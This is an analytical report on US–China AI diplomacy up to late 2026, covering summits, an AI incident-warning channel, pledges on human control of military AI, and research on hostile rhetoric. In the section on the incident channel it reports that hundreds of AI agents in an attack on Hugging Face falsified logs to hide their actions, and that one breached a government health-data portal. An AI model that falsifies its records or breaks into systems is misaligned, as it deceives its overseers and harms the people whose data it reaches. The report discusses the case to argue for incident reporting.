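| 2025 | No AI talks, but Trump decides to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China (December) | The United States adds 80 organisations, many of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist (March) |
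| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start an official AI dialogue | The United States sanctions Chinese companies and accuses Chinese groups of stealing AI |
| 8–14 September 2026 | – | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of covert distillation (8 September); Beijing replies to Amodei's essay (14 September) |
| 20–26 September 2026 | The United States proposes incident warnings, and the two governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | – |
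| October 2026 | – | Trump rejects joint safety work with China |
| 2–18 November 2026 | Military officials discuss crisis communications (2–3 November) | The United States restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres (16 November) |
| 19–20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep people involved in military decisions, and Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" |

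### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva six months later. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much, because neither had announced any plan to let AI make those decisions.

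Trump took office two months later, and the Geneva talks never resumed. The change of government explains this more simply than chip policy does. The new administration thought regulation would slow American companies down and had little interest in continuing its predecessor's work on AI safety. Chip policy does not explain the pause well, because Trump tightened some restrictions in 2025 and loosened others.

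### The Beijing summit in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

American agencies did not soften their treatment of China before Trump's summit in Beijing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and on Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the mayor of a California city of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

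The two leaders said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase also used in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps leaders end a summit on good terms, but it is a poor basis for a warning system because both sides must know what to report.

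### Accusations and an agreement in September

Americans in the industry were meanwhile asking for more cooperation. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's essay made coordination with China the last step in a plan to slow AI down.

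Relations between the United States and China did not look promising in September. The NSA, the FBI and CISA made their accusations about distillation on 8 September. The Chinese government replied to Amodei on 14 September, and Chinese state newspapers attacked his essay.

Six days later, at a meeting in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. (The Geneva talks had taken place outside those consultations.)

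Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create the incident channel. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

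The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "AI" each time. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", so his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". An "SI incident" could therefore involve an ordinary model as well as a superintelligent one.

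The White House said that China had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese state news agency's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), used only "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term, saying that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The disagreement did no harm at this stage, but the governments will need a common vocabulary if they ever define an incident.

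### From refusal to "joint guardrails"

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in October he rejected joint safety work with China. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that he did not want to share the American lead. It also quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow. He reasoned that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

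Bessent described more ambitious goals in a speech on 10 November, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet three days later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The rule did not disrupt preparations for the summit. On 17 November the Chinese official in charge of them said that APEC's members, which include the United States, had reached an important consensus on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy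 says*.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But on 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not explain what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. His statements are consistent if he objects to international regulators but not to a deal between two presidents.

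The same day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### What the agreements require

Taken literally, these agreements require very little.

| Agreement | What the governments promised | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | People will control decisions to use them | A way to check |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Any duty to act on what they hear |
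| Incident channel (September 2026) | To set up a line for warnings | A definition of an incident, staff at each end and a working line |
| Military AI (November 2026) | To launch no major operation without a person involved | A written text, a definition of "major" and a way to check |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | To agree on some | Their content and a date |

The incident channel would be the most useful if the governments completed it. VOA cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what the channel might handle, and reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents involved falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government portal for health data.

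If such an agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, its American developer would first have to notice, which is harder if the agent falsifies its logs, and then tell the US government. Someone there would have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report and, if it was, contact a Chinese official who would understand the warning.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites would probably meet the threshold. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, an agent that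 read patients' records without damaging anything might go unreported.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have more reason to report accidents, because a government would not warn an adversary of an attack it had ordered. But a government that receives a warning may be unable to tell whether the incident was an accident or an attack. The warning could also reveal a weakness in the sender's systems. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

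Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Their agreement specified teleprinters and a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line was working about ten weeks later. About ten weeks after the September summit, neither the United States nor China had announced that their channel was in service.

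A working phone line between governments is useful only if both are willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

The promise to keep humans in control of military AI is weaker than it sounds. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent first said people should be involved in "any military decisions", but then spoke only of "major" operations. Under the narrower version, an officer could approve an operation at the start and let AI choose every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks included the promise. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that commanders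 under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

### Whether hostile language blocks agreements

Hostile words and acts do not seem to have blocked cooperation. Neither side cancelled a summit, and Trump and Xi reached agreements soon after quarrels. They agreed on the incident channel about two and a half weeks after the distillation accusations, and on the military promise three days after the new chip rule.

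This evidence is limited because the two governments quarrel so often that almost any agreement would follow some hostile act. The dates show that the two countries can cooperate modestly despite hostility, but not whether Trump and Xi would have agreed to more if relations had been better.

China has broken off other talks with the United States over American actions on Taiwan. It cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China's main objection both times was to these actions, not to how Americans described China, so a crisis over Taiwan seems a greater danger to the AI dialogue than another harsh essay about China.

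Hostile language could still make it harder to win public support for cooperation, as Lorenzo Falcucci argued in his letter to The Straits Times about Amodei's essay. He does not name the study he relies on, but his description fits an experiment in Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025).

In October and November 2018, Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, and their main analysis covers 908 of them. Participants read about attacks by the terrorist group ISIS and were told that American military and intelligence chiefs wanted to cooperate with Iran to defeat ISIS in Syria. They then read about a fictional senator who had opposed cooperation with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing.

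The researchers varied the senator's party and his earlier statements. In half the cases, he had said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the others, he had called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil. Participants then rated their own support for cooperation from 1 to 4.

When the senator was a Republican, the average fell from 2.85 without the insults to 2.45 with them. The coefficients that Ghosn and Bayram report also imply the following shares of people who supported cooperation:

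| Senator's party | Earlier opposition without insults | Earlier opposition with insults |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 73% | 52% |
| Democrat | 69% | 62% |

The insults noticeably reduced support for cooperation, especially when they came from a Republican. But more than half of the participants still supported it in every case, even though the partner was Iran. Nearly three quarters supported it after a Republican senator firmly opposed it without insults.

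The study supports Falcucci's complaint less than his letter suggests. Amodei's warnings about China were milder than comparing a government to the devil. Ghosn and Bayram did not test whether calling a country an adversary has any effect. They also expect leaders to be less affected than the public, because leaders have secret information they can use to judge a deal.

Tone may matter even without dehumanising insults. In *Angry Rhetoric*, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo ran survey experiments about the World Trade Organization and found that belligerent language lowered support for international bodies, whatever the argument. This finding may not apply to China, which is a foreign military power and which many Americans already think badly of. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* found that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat from 2010 to 2020, so another harsh speech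 may change few minds.

Politicians also have reasons to keep using such language. The Carnegie Endowment lists national unity among the benefits leaders seek when they emphasise a foreign threat. A president may therefore denounce China to Americans while his officials negotiate with it. Falcucci suggests emphasising what both countries stand to lose, which might persuade the public without anyone having to call China harmless.

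### Shared dangers and trade deals

The subjects of the talks suggest that the two countries' interests matter more than their rhetoric. Bessent wants the dialogue to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These dangers could hurt both countries. The negotiators left out chips, where a concession by one side would help the other compete.

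The two governments' interest in the incident channel may have more to do with trade than with AI. The channel was one part of an eight-point package that also included a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs. The governments had also extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. China may have wanted the channel for its own sake, or accepted it as a minor concession to improve the mood for a trade deal. If the truce collapsed and the AI talks continued, that would be good evidence that both sides value the talks for safety.

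Trump's change of position between October and November is also hard to explain by the shared danger alone, because AI did not become much more dangerous in those few weeks. But he met Xi again, and KJZZ reports that technology outages were causing him trouble at home and had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A government acts on its interests only as its leaders understand them, and one meeting or a run of outages can change a president's mind.

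### Tough officials as negotiators

Hostility to China may help leaders make deals by protecting them from accusations of weakness. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could visit Beijing in 1972 with less risk of being called weak than a more conciliatory president. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it four years later.

Experiments give this idea some support. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) that Americans had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawkish president pursued it. This can be true even though Ghosn and Bayram found that insults by Republicans are harder to overcome. A reputation for toughness may reassure voters, while dehumanising insults make the later deal look immoral.

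Bessent fits the description of a tough negotiator. He leads the AI dialogue with China, and his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. KJZZ describes him as more hawkish than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling American chips to China. This record makes it hard for critics to accuse Bessent of forgetting the competition when he proposes exchanging safety methods with China.

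Toughness alone is clearly not enough, however. Biden also restricted chips, but his officials held one round of AI talks and secured one narrow promise. Trump has been personally warm towards Xi, which may have helped more than his administration's restrictions did. With only two presidents to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a hawkish reputation from the effects of a good relationship or of AI being much more capable in 2026 than in 2024.

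### Fears of containment and delay

Chinese officials worry that Americans will use safety as a reason to hold China back. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI but objected to defining security too broadly, according to Minh Phương's Vietnamese-language report in *Trung Quốc* (2026). On the day of the new chip rule, a foreign ministry spokeswoman again asked for international cooperation, and EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reported that the two governments remained in contact.

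Bessent has given Chinese officials grounds for this worry by using safety as an argument for staying ahead. While presenting the military promise, he said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

But the United States has not yet used the talks to contain China. It restricted chip exports before the talks began and has tightened the rules during them, so it did not need the talks to do so. None of the agreements limits what Chinese developers may build. Those developers might have more to fear from an exchange of testing methods, if American officials used the results to argue that other countries should ban Chinese models with weak safeguards.

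American officials fear that China will use safety talks to slow American companies while its own catch up. Trump has long argued that regulation would help China lead, and David Sacks doubts that anyone could verify Chinese compliance. So far, the agreements have not required any American developer to postpone a model, and American negotiators have not given up export controls in exchange for promises about safety.

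"Joint guardrails" could make both countries' fears more reasonable if they limited how fast companies could develop AI. The United States would risk its lead and have to trust China to comply, while China would have to accept a rule that might keep it in second place. Qian warns that unless Americans deal with their anxiety about losing to China, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

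The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, but Trump rejects global regulation. A deal between the two countries avoids that dispute, which may be why they have made more progress with each other than towards a shared global plan.

### Agreements that rest on two presidents

American officials were still trying to reassure China on 1 December, when Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change. But he insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year. By the definitions used for rivals and adversaries, Colby denied that China was an enemy but still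 treated it as an adversary.

Military contacts have grown too. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

Many Chinese specialists doubt that the improvement will last. Minval Politika's *Китай готовится к завершению эпохи разрядки*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Affairs article, describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before. China therefore wants to use his last two years to secure practical gains that a later president might keep.

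A successor could easily drop a promise recorded only in two presidents' accounts of a conversation. Written agreements can survive a break in relations. The Shanghai meeting, for example, took place under a maritime agreement the United States and China signed in 1998. China cancelled talks under it in 2022, and the two militaries resumed them in 2024.
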